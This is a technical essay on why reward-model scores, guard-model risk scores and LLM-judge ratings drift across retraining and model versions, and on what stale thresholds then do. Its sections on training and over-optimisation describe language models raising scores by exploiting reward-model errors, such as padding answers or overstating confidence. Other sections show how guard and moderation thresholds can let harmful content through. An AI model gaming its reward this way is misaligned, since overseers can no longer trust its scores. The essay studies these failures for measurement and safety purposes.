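On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below the threshold were unsafe (precision), and 55% of the unsafe responses scored below it (recall).

The reported precision and recall may not hold for the prompts where the threshold mattered. Responses to prompts with a safety tag received the safety score regardless of the threshold, so it affected only responses to other prompts, which were presumably less often unsafe. If half the responses in the test set were unsafe, the reported figures imply that about 7% of safe responses also fell below 0.15. On prompts where only 5% of responses are unsafe, the same threshold would then have a precision of about 30%.

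Meta produced the safety score by passing the raw score, r, through σ. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(r) is the probability that people prefer the response to one with a raw score of zero, but the zero point is arbitrary. The threshold of 0.15 corresponds to a raw score of −1.73. If retraining lowered every raw score by 1, responses that used to score 0.32 would score 0.15. If it raised every raw score by 1, responses that used to score 0.06 would be at the threshold. Neither change would affect the safety model's accuracy on pairs.

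Meta retrained its reward models as new preference data arrived and produced five successive RLHF versions of the chat model. For the rule, it reports one threshold and one pair of precision and recall figures, but not which version of the safety model they belong to or whether it refitted the threshold after retraining. Refitting may not have been necessary, because the threshold may have applied to only one version of the safety model. Up to the fourth version of the chat model, Meta used no PPO and instead fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring of several sampled responses.

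Meta also whitened the combined rewards, which normally means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Whitening removes a uniform shift from the training signal, but Meta applied it after the rule had chosen between the two reward models, so it could not correct the threshold.

There is some evidence that the scores were meaningful in practice. Three annotators rated responses on a seven-point scale, and Meta found that its reward models were well calibrated against these ratings overall, even though the models were trained on pairs of responses. But Meta also found that the best sampling temperature, which controls how varied the responses are, changed after RLHF, so it needed adjustment between rounds.

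### Choosing the best of several responses

The scores from an unchanged reward model can change meaning when developers use them to choose responses or to train a language model, and these two uses have different effects.

Let V be the true quality of a response to some prompt, ε the reward model's error, and U = V + ε the score. Suppose V and ε are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average quality of responses with score u is then

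m(u) = E[V | U = u] = u · Cov(V, U)/Var(U) = u/2.

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and a program picks the one with the highest score. This leaves m(u) unchanged, because the program sees only the scores and cannot favour good or bad responses among those with the same score. But it does make high scores much more common:

| Responses to choose from | Average score of the chosen one | Average quality of the chosen one |
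|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Only about 0.7% of single responses score above 3.5, although such scores are typical when the highest-scoring of 100 responses is chosen. If a developer checks scores against human judgements on 500 ordinary responses, only three or four of them will be in that range.

The relationship between score and quality may be quite different at scores higher than any the developer has seen. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a trick that gives it a score of 6 and a quality of −1. If the developer picks the highest-scoring of 16 responses, it will contain the trick only 1.6% of the time, and the average quality of the chosen responses will still be about 1.2. With 1,000 responses to choose from, the trick will appear 63% of the time and almost always have the highest score, which lowers average quality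 to about 0.2. A score of 6 means the same thing in both cases, but the developer had not seen one before choosing from 1,000 responses.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) observed a decline of this kind in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They took 32 responses to each prompt, had reward models choose from between 1 and 32 of them, and checked whether the chosen response was correct. On a set of programming problems, many reward models chose correctly less often when they had more responses to choose from. Some of the models were poor at ranking programs to begin with. InternLM2-7B-Reward preferred the correct program to an incorrect one in only 44% of pairs, which is worse than chance.

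### Training on the score

Training a language model on the score changes its responses, so it can change m(u) even at scores the developer has checked. The language model can raise its score by writing better responses or by exploiting the reward model's errors. For example, it might write longer responses or state more confidence, both of which reward models tend to favour.

In the normal example, suppose training leaves quality alone but raises the average error from 0 to δ. The average quality at score u is then

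m(u) = (u − δ)/2.

With δ = 1, the average quality of responses with a score of 2 falls from 1.0 to 0.5. A program that accepts responses scoring at least 2 also accepts more of them:

| | Before training, δ = 0 | After training, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of all responses | 0 | 1 |
| Average quality of all responses | 0 | 0 |
| Share accepted | 8% | 24% |
| Average quality of accepted responses | 1.3 | 0.9 |

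Real training usually improves quality as well. If average quality rises by μ and average error by δ, then

m(u) = (u + μ − δ)/2.

A given score comes to mean lower quality if the error has grown more than the quality, and higher quality if the quality has grown more. A rise in the average score does not show which has happened, because the average rises by μ + δ in either case. Only new human judgements, or another independent measure of quality, can show that.

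### Reward over-optimisation

If training keeps raising the score for long enough, true quality starts to fall, which is called *reward over-optimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a setting where the true reward was known. They used one reward model, the gold model, in place of human judges and trained other reward models, the proxies, to imitate it. They optimised language models against the proxies and tracked both scores.

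For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β·log d), with d = √KL,

where KL is the divergence of the trained language model from the original one. The constants α and β (which is unrelated to the KL penalty's weight) depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gold reward rises at first, peaks when log d = α/β − 1, and then falls. At e times the peak value of d, or about 7.4 times the peak KL, the formula gives a gold reward of zero, so the entire gain has disappeared.

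The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could predict how much gold reward a proxy of a given size would yield. Larger language models gained less from the training, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller models.

At a given KL divergence, adding a KL penalty increased the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The same proxy score therefore corresponded to a lower gold score with the penalty than without it.

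DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold reward.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the peak also depends on how much preference data the proxy was trained on. A KL limit that suits one reward model may therefore be too loose or too strict for its successor.

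All of these experiments used a gold model as the judge. They show how a proxy's scores diverge from those of the gold model it imitates, but the gold model also makes errors, and human judgements might follow a different curve.

### Retraining the reward model

Iterated RLHF is meant to counter over-optimisation. After each round, developers collect preferences on the language model's latest responses and train a new reward model on data that includes them. If the language model has learned to write needlessly long answers, people can mark them down, and the new reward model can learn to give them lower scores. Researchers at Anthropic used this approach in 2022, partly because their reward models were poorly calibrated at high scores, where there was little data.

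Wolf and colleagues tested how well retraining the reward model between rounds works. Their proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the language model reached a KL divergence of about 200 from its starting point. With retrained reward models, the gold reward stayed positive at similar distances as long as each round restarted from the supervised model. The gap between proxy and gold scores also narrowed from round to round, though some over-optimisation remained after four rounds.

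Training each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far worked best. Using only the latest preferences worked less well. When each round continued from the latest language model instead of restarting, better reward models often could not undo earlier over-optimisation. A language model that over-optimised again in the second round still had an average gold reward of zero or less in the third and fourth.

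Retraining can make a reward model's judgements more accurate, but it gives the scores a new zero point and spread. A threshold of 2 chosen for the third round's reward model has no defined meaning for the fourth round's, even if the fourth is better in every respect. Wolf and colleagues standardised proxy and gold scores before comparing their distributions, so that differences in scale would not count as disagreement.

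The problem also affects combining reward models from several rounds. Wolf and colleagues tried giving each response the lowest of its scores from all the reward models so far, so that a response scores well only if every model rates it highly. This makes sense only if the models share a scale. If one model's scores are all 5 points lower than the others', its score will nearly always be the lowest, and the other models will have almost no influence.

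Malik and colleagues found that RLHF works best when the reward model and the language model come from the same lineage, and that results can be much worse otherwise. A developer who switches to a new family of language models may therefore have to replace the reward model too, along with any thresholds on its scores.

### Putting scores on a common scale

One way to remove the arbitrary zero point is to compare each response with others to the same prompt. *Reference centering* subtracts the average score of several reference responses, which a chosen language model writes for that prompt:

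centred score = r(x, y) − average of r(x, y_ref).

A centred score of 1 means that the response scores one point above the average reference response for the same prompt. If retraining adds c(x) to every score for prompt x, the average shifts by the same amount, so the centred score stays the same. Retraining can still change how much quality one point represents, because centring does not fix the spread of the scores.

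Centering also discards useful information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used it to select the best 30% of responses from HelpSteer, where human ratings differ between prompts. For all six reward models, the selected responses were rated 0.07 to 0.33 points lower on average than those chosen by raw score, on a scale from 0 to 4. The drop was largest for one of the Skywork models, for which centering replaced half of the selected responses. The responses it removed had an average rating of 3.31, and those it added averaged 2.65.

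The training loss does not constrain the per-prompt offset c(x), but in practice the offset is not random. Reward models tend to give higher scores on prompts where the responses really are better, and centering removes this difference. After centering, a mediocre response among bad ones can score the same as an excellent response among good ones. Centering would probably do less harm on data like HelpSteer2, where average quality hardly differs between prompts.

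A centred score also depends on the reference responses. In the same study, changing the language model that wrote them changed the quality of the selected responses. A developer who centres scores would have to keep the reference responses fixed and score them again with each new reward model. The experiments compared raw and centred scores from the same reward model, so they do not show whether centring keeps a threshold valid after retraining.

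Other kinds of rescaling have similar limits. For one of their measures, Frick and colleagues rescaled each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1, so the highest-scoring response to every prompt gets 1 even if all the responses are bad. Whitening the scores in each batch makes a fixed threshold accept roughly the same share of every batch, whether or not the responses have improved.

Another approach is to tie the gaps between scores to human ratings. In *RewardVerse* (2026), Tang, Li and colleagues examined reward models that rate generated videos from 1 to 5 and found that the scores often bunched together in a narrow, high band. Giving one model explicit criteria raised the standard deviation of its scores from 0.26 to 0.47. They also added a loss that makes the difference between two videos' scores match the difference between their human ratings. This gives the gaps a meaning but doesn't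 fix the overall level of the scores, because adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the loss. They chose not to fit the ratings directly because they had only 30 pairs of videos for each aspect of quality and feared overfitting.

With enough ratings, a developer can train the reward model to predict them. For a group of responses to one prompt, the average squared error splits into two parts:

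average of (r − h)² = within-prompt error + (average r − average h)²,

where h is the human rating. The second part penalises any c(x) that moves the average score away from the average rating, so it fixes the zero point. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matching reward models with and without it. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained with both parts selected responses that people had rated 0.12 points higher on average. But the model trained without the second part was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt, with an accuracy of 76.1% against 75.3%. A developer who relied on the usual accuracy test would have picked the worse model for this purpose.

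Ratings fix the scale only for responses like the ones people rated. In the normal example, replacing U with U/2 gives a score that equals the average quality of the responses that receive it. Once training raises the average error by 1, responses with a rescaled score of 1.0 have an average quality of 0.5.

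## Risk scores and ratings when the model behind them changes

Developers mostly use reward-model scores inside their own training process. Risk scores and ratings often go to other organisations, which set thresholds on them but do not control when the model behind them changes.

### How a guard model produces a risk score

A *guard model* is a language model that developers have fine-tuned to label messages as safe or unsafe. It can check what users send to a chat model, what the chat model replies, or both. The guard writes its verdict as a word. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, describe how to turn the next-token probabilities at that point into a risk score. One keeps only the two verdict words and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to one:

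risk score = P("unsafe") / (P("unsafe") + P("safe")).

If P("unsafe") is 0.60 and P("safe") is 0.15, the score is 0.80. The remaining 0.25, spread over other tokens, doesn't affect the score. A guard that gave the two words probabilities of only 0.060 and 0.015 would also return 0.80, even though it would probably write something other than a verdict.

A guard model's score is σ(z_unsafe − z_safe), where each z is a logit, the raw output that the model converts into a word's probability. The formula resembles the one for reward models, but its zero point is not arbitrary. Training compares each guard score with a label, so adding a constant to every z_unsafe would change the loss. Because log loss is a proper scoring rule, a guard trained with it should give scores close to the true frequency of unsafe labels, at least on messages like its training examples and under the same labelling rules.

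As with Llama 2's safety threshold, a high score is less reliable where harmful messages are rare, as they usually are in real traffic. Suppose a guard is calibrated on data in which half the messages are harmful, so a score of 0.90 means the odds that a message is harmful are 9 to 1. If only 2% of an operator's messages are harmful, and they otherwise resemble the harmful messages in the data, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by 0.02/0.98, giving 0.18 to 1. Only about 16% of the messages that score 0.90 are then harmful.

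### Calibration of guard models

In 2024, Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guard models on public datasets of prompts and replies. These are the average errors for the six that classify both:

| Guard model | ECE on prompts | ECE on replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.227 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.232 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.240 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 0.227 | 0.261 |
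| Aegis Guard, permissive | 0.220 | 0.194 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.188 |

Calibration on prompts improved with each version of Meta's Llama Guard, while calibration on replies became slightly worse. The guard models were generally overconfident. On one set of prompts, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%. WildGuard had an expected calibration error of 0.197 even on test prompts from the same project as its training data, so unfamiliar data can't fully explain the miscalibration.

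A guard's calibration also depended on which chat model wrote the replies. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 0.058 on replies from Qwen and 0.394 on replies from Zephyr. Some of these differences may be due to chance if the groups of replies were small. Still, a developer who fine-tunes a chat model may change what a risk score means without modifying the guard.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested 13 more recent guards, including one of their own. Theirs, LLaDA-Guard, does not predict a verdict word. It estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and how probable if it were safe, and uses the difference:

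s = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe).

The risk score, σ(s), is the probability that the text is unsafe if safe and unsafe texts are equally common. The formula therefore makes explicit the assumption about how common harmful messages are. The averages below cover seven datasets outside LLaDA-Guard's training data.

| Guard model | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
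| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 0.118 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.119 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.126 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.127 | 0.13 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 0.142 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.161 | 0.17 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.166 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
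| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.198 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.258 | 0.21 | 0.63 |

LLaDA-Guard had the best average on all three measures, but its developers ran the comparison. When they read an ordinary verdict from the same trained model instead, its classifications were less accurate, but they do not report the effect on calibration. The low error could therefore come from the scoring method, the training data or the underlying model.

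Llama Guard 4 was worse calibrated than Llama Guard 3 on six of the seven datasets. Its log loss was more than three times as high but its Brier score was only slightly higher, which points to extremely confident errors. If a guard gives the true label a probability of one in a million, the log loss for that message is 13.8. About nine such errors per 100 messages would account for the whole increase in log loss. An operator who replaced version 3 with version 4 and kept the same threshold for automatic blocking would have relied on less trustworthy extreme scores.

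Expected calibration error (ECE) varied widely across the datasets in these averages. Granite Guardian 2B had an ECE of 0.033 on one set of replies and 0.654 on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Because every PHTest prompt is harmless, the true frequency of harm is zero at every score.

A risk score for a reply can also reflect the prompt before it. Lek and colleagues paired the same 250 safe replies with both safe and unsafe prompts and asked guard models to judge only the reply. Qwen3Guard labelled the replies unsafe 42 percentage points more often when the prompt was unsafe. For ShieldGemma, which has a separate instruction for judging replies, the difference was zero.

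Calibration errors from the 2024 and 2026 studies are hard to compare. Llama Guard 3's expected calibration error on the ToxicChat dataset was 0.145 in the 2024 study and 0.077 in the 2026 study. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the figures were 0.139 and 0.071. Both studies tested the same released model, so the gap probably comes from how they ran the tests or calculated the error. This gap is as large as many of the differences between model versions.

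### Fine-tuning a guard again

The 2024 results also include a before-and-after comparison of further fine-tuning, though Liu and colleagues did not design it as one. NVIDIA made both versions of Aegis Guard by fine-tuning the original Llama Guard on its own safety dataset. Some examples in that dataset are labeled "needs caution" because they are ambiguous. The defensive version learned to treat these as unsafe, and the permissive version as safe.

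| Dataset of prompts | Llama Guard | Defensive version | Permissive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.090 | 0.302 | 0.157 |
| ToxicChat | 0.110 | 0.205 | 0.082 |
| XSTest | 0.205 | 0.235 | 0.186 |
| Aegis (NVIDIA's own test set) | 0.296 | 0.164 | 0.226 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.286 | 0.080 | 0.126 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.326 | 0.097 | 0.165 |
| HarmBench | 0.681 | 0.505 | 0.594 |

The same fine-tuning reduced the defensive version's ECE by 0.206 on WildGuardMix and increased it by 0.212 on the OpenAI data, probably because it raised risk scores generally. That would improve calibration on datasets where the original guard missed a lot of harm, such as HarmBench, which consists of harmful requests, and worsen it where the guard's scores were already close to the right level.

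The two Aegis versions are meant to differ only in how they treat ambiguous content. A score of 0.8 means an estimated 80% chance that a message is unsafe or needs caution if it comes from the defensive version, but an 80% chance that the message is unsafe if it comes from the permissive one. Each version could be perfectly calibrated for its own definition. A developer who revises a content policy and then retrains the guard makes a similar change, so a threshold of 0.8 will then select a different kind of message.

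### Moderation services

Many programs get risk scores from an online service instead of running a guard model themselves. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for one such service, describes scores from 0 to 1 for 13 categories of harm, such as harassment and violence. Each score represents the model's confidence that the content belongs to that category. The service also returns a yes-or-no flag for each category.

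OpenAI says it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, and that policies built on the category scores "may need recalibration over time". The documentation's examples use the model name omni-moderation-latest, which does not identify a fixed version. A program that sends content to a reviewer when its violence score reaches 0.80 could therefore start sending more content, or less, without any change to the program. An operator who uses the flags instead does not have to choose a threshold, but depends on OpenAI's choice.

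Even without an upgrade, the same score can have two meanings. Seven of the 13 categories, including hate and harassment, work only for text, so the service returns zero for them when someone submits an image alone. That zero means the model did not check the image for that category, whereas a zero for text means it found almost no sign of it. Another field in the response shows which types of input each score covers, and a program has to read that field to tell the two apart.

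The Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores text for toxicity. Researchers used it widely to compare how often language models produce toxic text. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) found that the distribution of Perspective's scores had changed significantly as its developers retrained it. Evaluating the same language models at different times led to different conclusions.

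The usual practice of copying earlier results from published papers makes this worse. Suppose a paper reported an average toxicity of 0.50 for an old language model, and researchers now measure 0.40 for a new one. If the service's scores for such text have fallen by 0.12 since then, the old model's saved outputs would now score 0.38. Researchers who scored those outputs again would find that the new model is slightly more toxic.

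Some measures of toxicity also magnify small changes in the scores. RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that relies on Perspective, generates 25 continuations of each prompt and checks whether at least one scores 0.5 or more. If each continuation has a 4% chance of reaching 0.5, the chance that at least one of the 25 does is 64%. If retraining Perspective lowers the 4% to 2%, the 64% falls to 40%.

### Ratings of research papers

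Organisations increasingly use language models to grade work such as essays, research proposals and conference papers. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) asked 20 commercial models to review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a major machine-learning conference. The reviews date from 8 to 15 November 2026, before the conference made its decisions. The models used the official review form, on which ratings of 1 and 2 mean reject and 3 and 4 mean accept. The main test compared an earlier and a later model version from each of two companies on randomly chosen submissions.

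| Versions | Papers | Accepted by the earlier version | Accepted by the later version | Moved to rejection | Moved to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5 | 183 | 62% | 10% | 95 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 60 | 68% | 15% | 32 | 0 |

The share of accepted papers fell by 52 percentage points between the Claude versions and by 53 between the Gemini versions. Random variation can't explain this. When Guo repeated the reviews of a smaller sample with the same version, the decision changed for at most five of 24 papers, and some of those went from rejected to accepted.

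The acceptance rate fell unevenly. The five Claude Opus versions that Anthropic released between February and September 2026 accepted 82%, 46%, 54%, 17% and 12% of 22 to 24 papers. Of the human reviews of these papers, 31% recommended acceptance. OpenAI's models accepted between 0% and 29%, with no consistent trend.

Telling the judge what share of papers to accept widened the gap between the two models to 79 points. The original instructions said only that most submissions are not accepted. Guo replaced this with a statement that ICLR accepts about 30% and asked for ratings of 3 or 4 for roughly the top 30%. Opus 5.5 still accepted 12% of the smaller sample, while Opus 4.6 rose to 92%. Each model saw one paper at a time, so it had to estimate the cutoff for the top 30%.

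The later versions shifted the ratings overall but mostly kept the papers in the same order. Guo also asked each model to estimate a paper's percentile among all submissions. On 57 papers, the rank correlation between the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 was 0.73, even though their acceptance rates differed by 44 points. Repeat runs of the same version had correlations of 0.94 and 0.87.

Ratings can shift because a new model judges the papers differently or because it uses a different cut-off. Opus 4.6 gave a rating of 3 to papers it placed above about the 42nd percentile, while later Opus versions used cut-offs between the 52nd and 58th. The two Gemini models had almost the same cut-off, at the 60th and 62nd percentiles, but the median percentile they gave fell from 75 to 56.5.

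The ratings also varied little. The 20 models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of their 475 reviews, and two of OpenAI's models rated 23 of 24 papers a 2. On papers from the previous year with known decisions, these two models' ratings separated accepted from rejected papers no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.51. Their percentiles separated the papers better, with AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.72, so the models had some information about quality that their four-point ratings did not convey.

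### Critique and verdict

A later version could be harsher because it finds more faults or because it gives a lower grade for the same faults. To separate these, Guo removed all ratings and recommendations from the reviews and asked both versions to rate each remaining critique without seeing the paper. The total gap then splits into three parts:

gap = critique term + scorer term + verdict term.

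The critique term is the change in the acceptance rate when the later version's critique replaces the earlier one's and the same model rates both. The scorer term is the change when the later version replaces the earlier one as the rater of the same critique. The verdict term is the rest of the change. For example, Opus 4.6 accepted 65% of 79 papers in its own reviews but only 28% when it rated its own critiques, a gap of 37 points. For Opus 5.5, the rates were 14% and 7%, a gap of 7 points. The verdict term is the change in this gap, 7 − 37 = −30 points.

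| Versions | Papers | Gap | Critique | Scorer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.5 | 79 | −51 | −35 | +14 | −30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 24 | −71 | −51 | +1 | −21 |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol | 24 | −25 | −4 | 0 | −21 |

For Claude and Gemini, the text of the critiques accounts for a large part of the gap. When an OpenAI model rated the Claude critiques, the critique term was again −35 points, so it doesn't depend on a Claude model doing the rating. The term was still −24 points after another OpenAI model rewrote the critiques in neutral language. The rewritten critiques from Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, versus 12 for Opus 4.6. In a check of 30 papers, an OpenAI model found support in the paper for 83% of the Opus 5.5 weaknesses and 87% of the Opus 4.6 ones. If that check is reliable, Opus 5.5 found many more real faults,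 though not necessarily more important ones.

The other terms depend more on the set-up. When the raters could also read the paper, Opus 5.5 became the harsher rater of the same critiques. On 22 papers, the scorer term changed from +17 to −14 points, and the verdict term shrank from −39 to −18. So it makes little sense to call a version strict or lenient without saying what it reads before rating.

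The gap also depends on the papers. On 21 papers from the previous year's conference that neither version claimed to recognise, the two Opus versions differed by only 14 points. Opus 4.6 generally rated these papers lower, and because its cut-off was low, a moderate difference in percentiles greatly changed how many papers it accepted. A developer who tests a new judge on last year's papers could badly underestimate the change on this year's.

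These results don't show which version reviews better. Compared with human reviewers, Opus 4.6 accepted many more papers and Opus 5.5 accepted fewer. Guo registered tests against the conference's real decisions, which were due on 16 December 2026. One is whether the two Opus versions separate accepted from rejected papers equally well. If they do, most of the drift is in the level of the ratings, and a new threshold could correct much of it.

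### Three patterns in three pairs of judges

Zhang and Yang found a different pattern in each of three pairs of open models that graded research proposals. They drew 348 proposals from conference submissions that had human scores for soundness. For part of the set, they also knew which proposals were sound and which had serious flaws. Because the models' weights are public, they could fix the exact versions and run them under the same conditions.

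The table gives changes in the average score in standard deviations (SD). Kendall's τ compares how the two versions rank the proposals and equals 1 if the rankings are identical. The last column gives the share of the top 30% that changed.

| Versions | Change in average score | Kendall's τ | Change in the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 and 4 | 0.11 SD stricter | 0.51 | 39% |
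| Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.18 | 59% |

The main difference between the two Qwen versions was that the new one scored weak, average and strong proposals more leniently. The size of the change varied between proposals, and the best straight-line conversion from old to new scores explained less than 8% of that variation. Some of the variation is noise, because even two runs of the same version did not rank the proposals identically.

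The average score of the Gemma pair hardly changed, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, the new version gave scores 0.80 SD lower to the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 SD higher to those they had rated highest. Zhang and Yang treat this reversal as a sign of reordering, but it could also arise if the new version kept the same order and used more of the scale. The rank correlation between the two versions is better evidence of reordering, because it was 0.51, lower than the correlation between repeated runs of either version.

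The new Gemma judge was probably an improvement, because its average scores for sound and flawed proposals were 3.9 SD apart, compared with 1.0 SD for the old version. But a pipeline that kept its old threshold would have selected different proposals, even though the average score barely changed.

Mistral Small 3.2 wrote sensible critiques but gave 93% of the proposals the same score. When Zhang and Yang asked it only for a list of defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones, so it failed at turning its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning raised the standard deviation of the scores from 0.31 to 0.53, still well below that of the previous version of the model. On 48 code-review tasks, the same model's scores did not collapse in this way. Success on an unrelated benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge will work on a given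 task.

A new version might score differently because it knows more about the subject. To test this, the researchers gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap between the versions' scores by only 0.06 SD on average, which was not significantly different from zero. However, the facts, which a language model had extracted, covered few of the problems human reviewers had found, so better information might have narrowed the gap more.

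### Ratings of student essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared 12 judges on 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each judge scored every essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges included five pairs of older and newer models.

| Versions | Change in average score | Difference from human scores, before and after | Correlation with human scores, before and after |
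|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | +45 | −101, −56 | 0.51, 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | −133 | −56, −189 | 0.51, 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | −19 | −127, −147 | 0.55, 0.56 |
| Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | +125 | −148, −23 | 0.47, 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | +30, −40 | 0.50, 0.53 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. The largest, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, was 0.74 of the standard deviation of the human scores. A school that switched versions between two year groups of equal ability would have seen writing standards appear to fall sharply.

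The correlations with human scores barely changed, because correlation ignores the overall level of the scores. Sonnet 4.6 had a slightly higher correlation than Sonnet 4.5, but its scores were much further from the human scores. Developers who choose judges by correlation would have seen the change from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 as a small improvement.

Quadratically weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that does depend on the level, clearly changed in four of the five pairs, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would also stay the same while the scores shifted. It fell from 0.36 to 0.25 for the Sonnet pair with the biggest shift. Checking kappa would therefore have caught most of these changes, but it would not have shown whether the new judge was harsher or more lenient.

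The human scores come from websites where students submit practice essays, and nobody knows how many graders scored them or how consistently. That uncertainty affects how harsh each judge looks but not the difference between two versions. The results may also depend on the language and the instructions. When Sunkavalli reworded the grading instructions, the judges' ranking by harshness barely changed on the Portuguese essays but changed considerably on a separate set of English essays.

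Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable during Sunkavalli's study, after the Portuguese essays and before the English ones, because its provider had restricted access to older versions. An operator who loses access to an old version can no longer compare it with the new one on new work, and has only the scores it has already produced.

### Are newer judges harsher?

A newer judge can be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces. Guo compared 11 pairs of consecutive versions on peer review, and six of the changes lowered the acceptance rate by 25 to 71 points. The other five moved it by 12 points or less in either direction. In the essay study, two of the five changes made the judge more lenient, one of them by 125 points. Among Zhang and Yang's open models, Qwen and Mistral became more lenient, and the result for Gemma was unclear. They also tested two commercial pairs. GPT-5.5 was stricter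 than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's larger "pro" model was more lenient than its "flash" model, though those are two product tiers rather than an old and a new version.

Newer judges can therefore be harsher or more lenient than older ones. The studies chose their models for convenience, so they cannot show how often each happens. A model's strictness can also vary with the task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored essays 147 points below the human graders, but it accepted far more conference papers than human reviewers did.

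Zhang and Yang suggest that the direction of the change in scores depends on how the old judge erred. The old Qwen model scored sound proposals too low, and its successor was more lenient. The old Gemma model scored flawed proposals too high, and its successor was stricter on them. Nova also fits this, since its older version was harsh and the newer one scored close to the human graders. Claude Sonnet does not, because version 4.5 was already harsher than the human graders and version 4.6 was much harsher still.

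### Version changes and fine-tuning

These studies show that scores drift between versions, but most cannot show that fine-tuning caused the drift. A company that releases a new version may have changed the pre-training data, the model's size or its design, as well as the later training. It may also have changed the software that runs the model and the model's hidden instructions. Sunkavalli used a single cloud service for all the models and points out that each comparison combines the model with the service's software.

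Hidden instructions alone can greatly change a model's ratings. Guo ran the Claude models through Claude Code, a program that adds its own instructions to every request. Replacing these instructions with one short sentence lowered Opus 4.6's acceptance rate from 82% to 57% but didn't change any of Opus 5.5's ratings. An update to such a program could therefore shift one model's acceptance rate by 25 points even if the model stayed the same. The two versions still differed by 43 points with the short sentence, so the hidden instructions explain only part of the gap.

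Zhang and Yang ran the open models themselves with fixed weights, so changes in serving software cannot explain those results. The Gemma versions differ in size and generation, so the Mistral pair comes closest to isolating the effect of later training. Both Mistral versions come from the same pre-trained model, and Mistral described version 3.2 as a minor update, but it produced the collapse. It is unclear whether Mistral continued training version 3.1 or started again from the pre-trained model, and only the first would be a further round of fine-tuning.

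## What a fixed threshold does after scores have moved

When a model's scores change and a program keeps its old threshold, the program starts making different decisions. The consequences depend on what the threshold is for and whether scores have risen or fallen. The items in this table stay the same while their scores change.

| Decision | If scores rise | If scores fall |
|---|---|---|
| Accept an answer without review if confidence is high | More wrong answers get through | People review more answers that are right |
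| Abstain (give no answer) if confidence is low | The model answers questions it should decline | The model declines questions it could answer |
| Pass a question to a stronger model if confidence is low | Hard questions stay with the weaker model | Easy questions go to the expensive model |
| Send a case to a person if its risk score is high | Reviewers receive more harmless cases | Harmful cases don't reach a reviewer |
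| Block content if its risk score is high | The program blocks harmless content | The program lets harmful content through |
| Keep an example for the next round of training if confidence is high | More wrong examples enter the training data | The training data shrink and lose hard examples |

A rise in confidence or a fall in risk scores is usually the more dangerous change. Both are easy to miss because they lead to fewer reviews and blocked messages, and operators rarely investigate a drop in either.

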